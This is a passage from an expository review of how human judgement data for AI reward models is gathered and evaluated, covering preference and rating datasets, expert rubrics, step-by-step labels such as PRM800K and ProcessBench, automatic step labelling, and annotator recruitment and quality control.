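| Margin Bradley-Terry | Direction and strength | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Direction and strength | 92.7 |
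| Regression on five attributes | Ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | Both | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | Both | 94.1 |
| Writing a reason, then a verdict | Written reasons and direction | 88.1 |

Extrapolation means pushing the model's parameters further in the direction in which the second stage of training had moved them.

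Most of these gaps are too small to rank the methods. With 2,985 tasks, a score near 92% has a margin of error of about one point, although testing every model on the same tasks makes comparisons somewhat more precise. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report. They tried three learning rates and tested four saved versions per run, so each score may be the best of 12. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly matched RewardBench prompts, the combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a drop as large as the gain from extrapolation.

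The 0.3-point gap between scaled Bradley-Terry and helpfulness regression is not useful evidence on whether to collect preferences or ratings. The 1.2-point gap between the regular and scaled Bradley-Terry losses is better evidence that preference strength is worth recording, but one benchmark from 2024 can't settle the question. The model trained on written reasons scored far enough behind that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

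There is stronger evidence that preferences add something to ratings. Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs, treating the higher-rated response as the winner, and trained a chatbot directly on them. It scored 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. A chatbot trained on the annotators' actual preferences scored 40.4. The standard errors were about 1.4 and 1.7, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, though the judge was a language model.

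### Written reasons

The annotators' written reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference average about 480 characters. To use them, the researchers trained a model to read both responses, write a comparison like an annotator's and then name the winner. This model scored 88.1, slightly below the 90.0 scored by the same model trained to name only the winner.

Explanations can still help a reward model if it learns to write its own. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models that write a critique before giving a score. The best one reached 75.1% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, compared with 73.7% for the best Bradley-Terry model. But the two models were trained from different base models, and writing critiques takes over 100 times as much computation per judgement.

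Written reasons are also useful for auditing. Annotators cited correctness in 61.4% of the HelpSteer2-Preference reasons, verbosity in 23.6% and stylistic qualities such as politeness in only 5.9%, according to a language model's classification. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators followed the instruction to judge substance. But annotators may also have known which reasons to give, and a friendly tone could have swayed them without their mentioning it.

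### Instructions become part of the label

Annotators apply the developer's rules as well as their own taste. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They also tie the strength of a preference to the kind of fault, so annotators should choose "much better" when only one answer is correct, even if they consider the error trivial. A "much better" label, scored as 3, therefore partly reflects this rule, and the scaled loss gives the label three times the weight of a slight preference.

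For the coding pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether the code worked, had enough comments and followed established style. A reward model trained only on these pairs scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding tasks, little better than guessing, while one trained only on the science and mathematics pairs scored 66.7%. The researchers suggest that the coding model had learned to reward presentation, whereas the benchmark measures only correctness.

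The coding model's results on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, fit this explanation. It scored 94.0% when the better response was also longer or more heavily formatted, the highest of any model trained in the study, but 52.2% when the worse response was. However, nobody labelled the same pairs without the instruction about style, so something else about the coding data may have caused the difference.

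How vendors train annotators can have a similar effect. Judgements in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference are milder, and if this reflects the vendor's training rather than the responses, the scaled loss gives those annotators less influence simply because they state weaker preferences.

### Criteria lists written by experts

A rubric breaks quality into requirements that a grader can check one at a time. For *PRBench* (2025), finance and law experts wrote a rubric for each prompt and weighted each criterion from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Each criterion had to cover a single point and contain all the information needed to grade it. A developer can use the rubric score directly as the reward, without collecting preference pairs, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025).

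*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of recording judgements, with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. A language model was told to write excellent, good or intermediate answers to each task. The lawyers scored answers against expert-written lists of criteria on some tasks and compared pairs of answers on others. Their comparisons favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and their scores did so 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one answer took 4.7.

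Answers of different quality earned the same points on about three-quarters of the lists' individual criteria. To test how much the comparisons depended on length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answer in 300 further comparisons, reversing which answer was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer. If that share held throughout the study, the comparisons would have been right only about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the lists' 54%. But longer legal answers may be better because they cover more exceptions, so removing the effect of length could also remove some real differences in quality.

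Experts also disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 doctors on chatbot answers to medical questions. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in doctors' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so replacing the strictest and most lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when prompts lacked context or were ambiguously worded, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

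Expert lists are expensive, which keeps the datasets small. *ProfBench* (2025) covers only 80 tasks, partly because people such as physicists with doctorates and industry experience were hard to recruit. *Rubrics as Rewards* instead uses lists that language models wrote from reference answers. This saves money but may lose much of what an expert would include. *RubricBench* (2026), which has human-written criteria for 1,147 pairs, reports a 27% gap in accuracy between judgements based on human lists and those based on model-written ones.

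AI can also do the grading, and it is very consistent. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded the same answers eight times and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria. But people may still disagree with consistent verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of criteria made AI judges agree more with one another, but not more with people.

Criteria can also be combined with comparisons. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built a test set covering text, images, video and audio by having annotators write criteria for each prompt, then label the better response, or a tie, under each criterion. One response can therefore win on detail and lose on brevity without anyone having to decide which matters more. The extra step added errors. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15% because the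 three annotators' preferences conflicted.

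## Labelling the steps of a solution

With step labels, annotators judge each line of reasoning in an answer, whereas a list of criteria has them judge separate qualities of the whole answer. PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, applies this method to competition mathematics, and researchers were still testing against it in 2026.

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems, which produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They compared process supervision (training a reward model on step labels) with outcome supervision (training it on final answers) and found similar performance. Lightman and colleagues later repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger language model and about 80 times as many labels.

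### What the three labels mean

Annotators gave each step a positive, neutral or negative label. According to their instructions, a neutral step was correct and reasonable in context, and contained only easily verified calculations. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so a correct step could get a negative label if it skipped too much working.

Elsewhere in their paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral as a label for ambiguity, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. This definition overlaps with the one in the instructions but doesn't match it. Under the instructions, "I need to find the largest number that divides both" is neutral because it makes no progress, though it isn't ambiguous. Anyone reusing the dataset therefore can't assume that a neutral label means the annotator was unsure.

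The team included a neutral label so that developers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. The decision made little difference when the process reward model was used to choose between whole solutions. The model picked a correct answer to 78.2% of test problems when neutral counted as good and 77.4% when it counted as bad.

A negative label doesn't show what went wrong. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, had a language model sort PRM800K's negative steps into mathematical errors and inconsistencies with the question or earlier steps, and they discarded any step in which it found no fault. A reward model trained on the result scored 65.0 on PRMBench, a test of error detection, while one trained on the original labels scored 58.3. With more training data, the reward model scored 67.7, and merging the two error types lowered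 that by only 0.4 points. Much of the improvement over the original labels may therefore have come from discarding doubtful ones.

### Why labelling stops at the first error

One reason Lightman and colleagues ended each task at the first negative step was to keep their comparison of process and outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of label give the same information about a fully correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first error. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage.

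The other reason was cost. If a problem has no answer that a program can check, a person checking a solution must look for its first mistake anyway, and recording where it is takes little extra work.

Steps after an error are also hard to label. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when x is 3. The next lines may apply valid algebra to the wrong number, so annotators could reasonably call them correct or incorrect. Uesato and colleagues avoided the question by marking every step after the first major mistake as incorrect.

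Labelling that stops at the first mistake leaves out any later correction. If a language model makes an error in step 3 and corrects it in step 6, a PRM800K record of that solution would still end at step 3. The usual scoring rule multiplies the step probabilities, so the low score for step 3 also lowers the score for the whole solution, even if the model corrected the error.

### Two phases and ten rounds

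In the first phase, annotators built solutions with the language model. The model proposed several versions of the next step, and the annotator labelled each one positive, negative or neutral. If all were negative, the annotator could write a step. The solution then continued from a positive step picked at random, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. Many solutions became a long series of reasonable remarks that made little progress, others needed constant correction, and the alternative steps were often repetitive. This phase supplied only about 5% of the dataset, or 40,000 labels.

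For the second phase, the model wrote complete solutions in advance, and annotators read each one until they reached an error or the end. Lightman and colleagues ran this phase in ten rounds. In each round they:

1. sampled many solutions to each problem
2. used a program to find those with a wrong final answer
3. scored these with the latest process reward model
4. sent the highest-scoring ones to annotators
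5. retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far

The team calls a solution "convincing" if the reward model scores it highly but its final answer is wrong. The model must have misjudged at least one step of such a solution, and an annotator can show which. An obvious blunder that the model already scores low would teach it less. Selecting convincing solutions depends on the answer-checking program, which sometimes marked correct answers as wrong.

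Before joining the second phase, annotators took a 30-question test and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Each round then included 10–20 check problems, mixed at random with the ordinary ones. The team used the results to remove annotators whose work had become too poor and to prepare lessons on common mistakes. For these questions, the researchers had marked every step that an annotator could reasonably call incorrect, so some allowed more than one answer.

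Annotators could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method. The answer sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings.

Annotators produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, the team dropped the check questions and the labels from tasks that annotators could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Dropping the unfinished tasks probably made the training set somewhat easier to judge than the model's solutions overall.

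| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps that are correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Most steps are correct even though most solutions are wrong, because a wrong solution contributes all its correct steps before the first error. An outcome reward model would instead be trained on about six wrong solutions for every correct one.

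### Process against outcome supervision

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models on 500 problems held out from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. The process model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding results as 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for majority vote, which picks the most common answer without a reward model. The process model was therefore right on 29 more problems than the outcome model. Its lead also grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

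The same models chose among 100 solutions to each question from recent American science and mathematics exams, which were too new to be in GPT-4's training data.

| Exam | Questions | Process model | Outcome model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
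| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The rows add up to 234 questions, although the paper's text gives the total as 224. The process model's lead in chemistry and physics is encouraging because its step labels covered only mathematics. The outcome model did worse than majority vote on all three AP exams.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. The process model learned mostly from solutions that looked convincing but reached wrong answers. The choice of solutions may therefore explain some of the process model's lead. The team did not train an outcome model on the PRM800K solutions alone, because so few of them reach the correct answer. Adding those solutions to the random sample did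 not help.

The outcome model also learned from some wrong labels, because answer checking marks a solution correct even if it reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think the MATH dataset may exaggerate this weakness.

### The controlled comparison and its simulated annotators

To separate these effects, the team needed to label the same solutions in several ways, which would have cost too much with people. They used their large process reward model in place of annotators, to train much smaller reward models. A step counted as incorrect if the large model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. The team then trained three series of small models on identical solutions:

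- one with the large model's step labels, up to the first error
- one with a single label per solution, positive only if the large model approved every step
- one with a single label per solution from checking the final answer

The researchers trained each series on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and had the resulting models choose among 500 solutions. Step labels gave the best results at every size. The large model's verdicts on whole solutions came second, ahead of answer checking. Since the solutions and the source of the labels were held constant, showing where the error was must have helped.

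Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of locating errors from outcome labels alone. A model trained on outcomes has to infer which of perhaps 15 steps caused a failure. On hard problems nearly every solution contains an error, so one more "incorrect" label adds little information. They also think scale explains why Uesato and colleagues found no difference, because a few step labels and many outcome labels gave similar results in the new experiments too.

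However, a simulated annotator applies the same standard every time, whereas people get tired, misread and disagree. The small models were also learning the judgements of another language model, which may be easier to imitate than a person's. The experiment shows that step labels help if they are consistent, but not how much human inconsistency reduces the benefit. It also compares step and outcome labels on equal numbers of solutions, not equal budgets. In mathematics, checking final answers costs almost nothing, so a developer could get far more outcome labels for the same money.

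Using the same set-up, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labelling selected solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones, which is the best-known figure for selective labelling. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the wrong ones it scored highest, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The large model then labelled the steps. The estimate comes from comparing how quickly results improved with and without selection.

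The estimate doesn't apply directly to PRM800K's ten rounds, because the simulation selected solutions only once, with a fixed reward model. When the team retrained that model between rounds, as they had done for PRM800K, training became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the results were no better. The figure of 2.6 also doesn't account for the annotator's time. Subtle errors take longer to find than obvious ones and are easier to miss, so the saving in wages is probably smaller than the saving in labels.

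### What PRM800K leaves out

All of PRM800K's problems come from MATH, and models based on GPT-4 wrote all of the solutions. Training a reward model on it therefore covers only mathematics and the kinds of mistakes those models make. The training set also includes 4,500 of MATH's official test problems, which the team added to avoid labelling the same 7,500 training problems too often. That leaves 500 MATH test problems on which developers who train on PRM800K can fairly test their models.

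The PRM800K paper doesn't report how often two annotators assigned the same label. Uesato and colleagues had a second annotator label 20% of their solutions and removed the work of annotators who agreed too rarely with the others. PRM800K's 75% pass mark was for agreement with the researchers, on questions the researchers picked, so it doesn't show how often annotators agreed with each other. Without that figure, nobody can determine the highest accuracy a reward model could reach when tested on these labels.

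### Later sets of human-checked steps

ProcessBench gives some idea of how much experts disagree. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, collected solutions by 12 open language models to problems from four sources and asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first error. Three experts first judged each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed, and discarded the solution if no three of the five did. This left 3,400 solutions.

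| Source of problems | Level | Right answers with a flawed step | First three experts agreed (solutions with an error) | First three experts agreed (solutions with no error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These agreement rates leave out the discarded solutions, which were about 30% of the total. With those included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of solutions. The experts also had reference solutions to consult, which PRM800K's annotators did not. Pinpointing the first error is a strict test, since two experts who both reject a solution count as disagreeing if one objects to step 4 and the other to step 5.

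The best evidence for collecting step labels is how often solutions with right answers contain a flawed step. On the hardest problems, more than half of them did, and a program that checked only the answer would have approved them. The solutions came from 2024 models, so the rates may be lower for current ones, but Zheng and colleagues found that the rate rose with difficulty for every model.

ProcessBench scores a reward model by combining its accuracy on flawed solutions, $a_{\text{error}}$, with its accuracy on correct ones, $a_{\text{correct}}$:

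$$F_1 = \frac{2 \, a_{\text{error}} \, a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{error}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

A model that approves every solution gets 100% on the correct ones and 0% on the flawed ones, so it scores 0. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5 across the four sources. It scored 50.7 and 44.3 on the two Olympiad sets, whose problems are harder than those in PRM800K. Three models trained on one kind of automatic label scored below 25 on both sets. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not trained specifically for this task, averaged 87.9.

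*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) took correct solutions from PRM800K and used a language model, GPT-4o, to insert particular faults, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition. The resulting benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked 10% of the items and judged just over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. If the rest are similar, up to 500 items in the full set would fail the same check. People scored 83.8 on the benchmark, and the best AI model scored 68.8.

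PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors. PRM800K's annotators would probably have labelled many such steps neutral, and developers usually treat neutral as correct. This may be why the model trained on PRM800K scored only 48.6 on redundancy, compared with 62.1 on factual errors.

Both benchmarks consist mainly of problems with short answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers proofs and other open-ended work. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees, labelled all 1,860 steps, including those after the first error. They marked a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake or made a claim without enough justification.

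A reward model from the Qwen team scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task here. Random guessing would score 50 on this measure, and GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weaker models failed mainly by approving nearly every step. In one case, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one value. The annotators rejected the step, but an open model used as a checker accepted it.

Labelling took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review. This averages about two and a half hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step. The dataset is therefore small, which makes its scores imprecise.

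### Estimating step labels by finishing the solution

The high cost of human step labels led researchers to look for automatic ones. The most common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the known answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, define two versions of the label. With K completions, where $c_k$ is 1 if completion k reaches the right answer and 0 if not:

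$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k} \, c_k$$

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds.

Neither version measures whether the step is correct. As *SCAN* (2025) explains, a reward model trained on such labels learns how likely the completing model is to reach the right answer from that point. A wrong step may look correct because a capable model repairs it, and a correct step may look wrong because a weak model fails after it. The table gives an invented example with hard labels.

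| Step | Success rate of each completion | Chance of a "correct" label, K = 8 | Chance of a "correct" label, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but the problem is hard | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Wrong, but the model sometimes repairs it | 20% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

With more completions, the correct step is more likely to be labelled correct, but so is the wrong step. Soft labels would do no better here, since the wrong step would score about 0.2 and the correct one about 0.1.

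Xie and colleagues compared automatic hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Across seven completing models, the automatic labels matched the human ones only 61.0–66.5% of the time. Larger models were no better, perhaps because they make fewer errors but also repair more.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested each version on ProcessBench and had it choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven other benchmarks.

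| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd, a public dataset) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions (the team's own) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI annotator | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels produced the model that was best at finding errors, and it used the fewest samples. On grade-school problems, the team's own set of completion labels gave a higher score than the human-labelled PRM800K (74.0 against 68.2), but on Omni-MATH it gave a much lower one (19.8 against 44.3). This fits the explanation above, since models completing a solution fail more often after a correct step when the problem is hard.

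The models ranked differently when they were used to choose among eight solutions, and none of the four beat majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test counts only final answers, so a reward model may lose a point for correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step. They also looked at ProcessBench solutions with right answers but flawed steps. The PRM800K model located the error in 38.2% of these, and the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd did so in 3.8%.

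Part of PRM800K's lead may come from its solutions rather than its labels, since the solutions come from OpenAI's models and were selected to be convincing. In the table, only the team's own completion labels and the AI annotator's labels cover identical solutions, and the AI annotator's labels did better by 6.4 points. The comparison has no human labels for those solutions.

Combining two methods greatly improves automatic labels. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the completions and an AI annotator placed the first error at the same step, which reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 from human labels. In the other test, it picked right answers 67.6% of the time, slightly ahead of majority vote. The two methods fail in different ways, so a label that both support is more likely to be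 right. ProcessBench may favour this model somewhat, because the filter's AI annotator and many of the benchmark's solutions come from the same family of Qwen models.

To address the bias, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful completion and discount it if it had reached the answer by correcting the step in question. They then trained a reward model in several rounds, replacing any label that differed sharply from the reward model's own prediction. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first change and 57.4 after both. That is about the same as the score from training on PRM800K, though Xie and colleagues used no human step labels in training.

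The remaining errors still matter. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports an experiment in which some of PRM800K's labels were flipped. A reward model that outputs a score directly was highly sensitive to the noise, while one that writes out its reasoning first was less affected on mathematics. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that automatic step labels can still be worse than those from people or AI annotators, though filtering by agreement helps. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on inferred step labels scored very low on ProcessBench. The Qwen team's filtered model scored highest in that comparison, so the result supports using good step labels but not necessarily human ones.

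### Human step labels when a computer can check the proof

AI systems now write some research-level proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a program checks every step against the rules of logic. A human label of "correct" adds almost nothing to these proofs, because the program is more reliable than any annotator and shows which line fails. A developer training a model to write formal proofs can base the reward on the program's output and has little need for human step labels like those in PRM800K.

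A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because the program will accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. The program will also accept valid but pointless steps, so a person has to identify those too. PRM800K's annotators would have marked them neutral.

Most mathematical explanations that people read are in ordinary prose, which must be translated into a formal language before a computer can check it. The translation may introduce an error that makes the check fail, or fill a gap in the original so that the check succeeds. In Hard2Verify, for example, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one value, and a helpful translator could fill that gap without anyone noticing.

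Formal checks are often unavailable outside mathematics. No proof checker can check whether a step in a diagnosis gives enough weight to a symptom, for example. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes MR-Ben, a benchmark of reasoning errors that covers physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and code as well as mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* notes that people charge more to label long reasoning in fields such as law and medicine than in mathematics, so developers have often used AI annotators there, which has led to more errors. Human step labels would therefore be most useful in fields like these, where they are also most expensive.

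Human step labels are becoming more useful for testing than for training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to find errors by distilling a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions, but still relies on ProcessBench's human labels to measure how well it works. Xie and colleagues needed PRM800K's test labels to find out how inaccurate completion labels were. A test set can be far smaller than a training set. At Hard2Verify's rate, labelling 200 difficult solutions takes about 500 hours, while labelling PRM800K's 75,000 solutions would take nearly 190,000 hours.

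## Recruiting and checking annotators, and whose views they bring

Annotators differ in what they know, why they do the work and how closely developers can check it. Public preference datasets draw on five main sources of labour.

| Source | Example | Skill | Incentive | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | HH-RLHF | General reading ability | Pay for each task, which rewards speed | Skimming, little fact-checking |
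| Volunteers | OpenAssistant | Varied | Interest in the project | Avoiding long or dull tasks |
| Managed contractors | HelpSteer2 | Fluent English and training in the guidelines | Pay and continued access to work | Giving the answer that reviewers seem to expect |
| Specialists | HelpSteer3-Preference | A degree, work experience or a language | Higher pay | Professional standards that users may not share |
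| Users | ChatGPT's side-by-side answers | Knowing what they wanted | Finishing their own task | Careless clicks |

A large dataset can come from very few people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH-RLHF had 115 annotators and that 28 of them made most of the comparisons. If those 28 made just half, they averaged about 3,000 each, so one person's habit, such as favouring answers with bullet points, could affect thousands of labels. Nobody outside Anthropic can look for such habits, because the released data doesn't show who made which choice.

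OpenAssistant had far more people, but volunteers choose their own work. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on its data did poorly at summarising, rewriting, classifying, extracting facts and answering questions about a supplied text. These tasks usually involve reading a long passage, and the team suspects that volunteers found them unappealing. For the original HelpSteer, the team hired about 200 contractors through Scale AI and gave them many such tasks.

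Wang and colleagues recruited software engineers, fluent speakers of other languages, and, for the science part, people with relevant degrees to annotate HelpSteer3-Preference. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who take this better-paid work as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They have the expertise, but many do it because other work is scarce.

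### Users as annotators

Users know better than any contractor what they meant by a question, and they supply judgements at almost no cost. Cai and Li point out in *Users as Annotators* (2025) that users also have no reason to choose carefully. A company can't add check questions to their conversations, because the users write the prompts.

Cai and Li's solution is to show answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and to track how often each user picks the stronger one:

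$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here μ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention). If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%.

The method needs many votes per user. Suppose a company has 20 votes from each user and keeps users who picked the stronger model at least 12 times. It would keep about 25% of the random clickers and lose 11% of the attentive users. With 100 votes and a threshold of 60, these errors fall to about 3% and 1%.

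The company also has to know μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. Their main analysis assumes μ is the same for everyone. A user who reads carefully but likes the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would discard their votes. Grouping similar users first, as Cai and Li propose, would reduce this problem.

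### Controls, from entry test to removal

A developer that pays annotators can check them at several points. Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, is a well-documented example. Its annotators chose the best of four chatbot answers.

Candidate annotators for the original HelpSteer dataset completed trial assignments, including an English test, and PRM800K's annotators also had to pass a test. Such tests measure what people can do when they are trying to get the job, but not how carefully they will work later.

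HelpSteer's contractors took a training course that ended with rating 35 sample responses. Community Alignment's annotators each completed ten practice conversations. They worked in groups of 500 people who shared a country and language, and the whole group had to meet a standard before anyone could start the real work.

About 9% of Community Alignment's training tasks were hidden attention tests. For example, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one of the four responses would be an essay. The others might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Annotators who failed two tests had to leave, and a group of annotators could proceed only if it passed at least 85% of its tests.

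These tests catch people who don't read at all. Someone who skims will still notice that a recipe isn't an essay, and someone who clicks at random has a one in four chance of passing. An annotator who did only the ten required conversations saw about one test on average, so the rule about two failures can't have caught many people at that stage. Harder checks need a known right answer, as PRM800K's check problems have, so they are of little use when annotators are asked which of two good answers they prefer.

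**Review.** Community Alignment's annotators explained every choice in writing during their training, and 28% of their choices afterwards. Auditors rated explanations from over 1,000 randomly chosen training conversations, and a group of annotators could proceed only if at least 85% were medium or high quality. For HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, at least two people reviewed every annotation.

Checking annotators' work can narrow the range of people who take part. Community Alignment's annotators wrote their explanations in English, even in Brazil and Italy, so that the vendor could audit every explanation. The vendor therefore recruited only people who knew some English. Zhang and colleagues warn that the annotators' choices may not represent people who speak no English.

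The Meta team mostly responded to poor work with more guidance, but it also removed over 350 people who failed several checks. Wang and colleagues report that the vendor for HelpSteer2 discarded the work of annotators it no longer trusted or whose agreement with others was consistently low.

Removing annotators for low agreement makes sense when the guidelines define a good answer, as HelpSteer2's did, but it is riskier for matters of taste. If 70% of annotators prefer one style and 30% another, those in the majority agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 70% of the time, and those in the minority about 30%. A rule that removes the people who agree least would remove the minority, however careful they are.

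### A possible vendor effect

Vendors recruit and train annotators, so two vendors may produce different labels from the same guidelines. HelpSteer3-Preference shows signs of this. In the parts that Scale AI's annotators labelled, the most common judgement was that one response was "better" (a value of 2 or −2). In the multilingual part, whose annotators came from the vendor Translated, judgements clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements.

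The rival explanation is that ShareGPT's multilingual prompts were easy enough for most models to answer well. The table shows the evidence for each explanation, including evidence from the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. The spread is the standard deviation of the preferences, so a larger number means stronger judgements.

| Data | Vendor | Main prompt source | Judgements cluster near | Spread |
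|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
| STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.72 |

Neither the choice of vendor nor the source of the prompts explains every row. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, whose preferences were as mild as Translated's, and the coding prompts came from ShareGPT but still drew strong judgements. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects. Coding answers may also differ more clearly, since one program may run and the other fail.

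A developer could settle the question cheaply by giving both vendors the same few hundred randomly chosen pairs. If one vendor's annotators still chose "slightly better" much more often, the difference would come from the people or their training. The developer could then correct for it, if the dataset records which vendor supplied each label.

### AI-written judgements and speeding

Annotators can now take a shortcut by asking a chatbot which response is better. Wang and colleagues let HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators search the web but banned language models, and both vendors took measures to enforce the ban. Zhang and colleagues removed annotators from Community Alignment who copied and pasted explanations or appeared to use AI to write them. Neither team reports how many annotators it caught, so the rate of AI use in these datasets is unknown.

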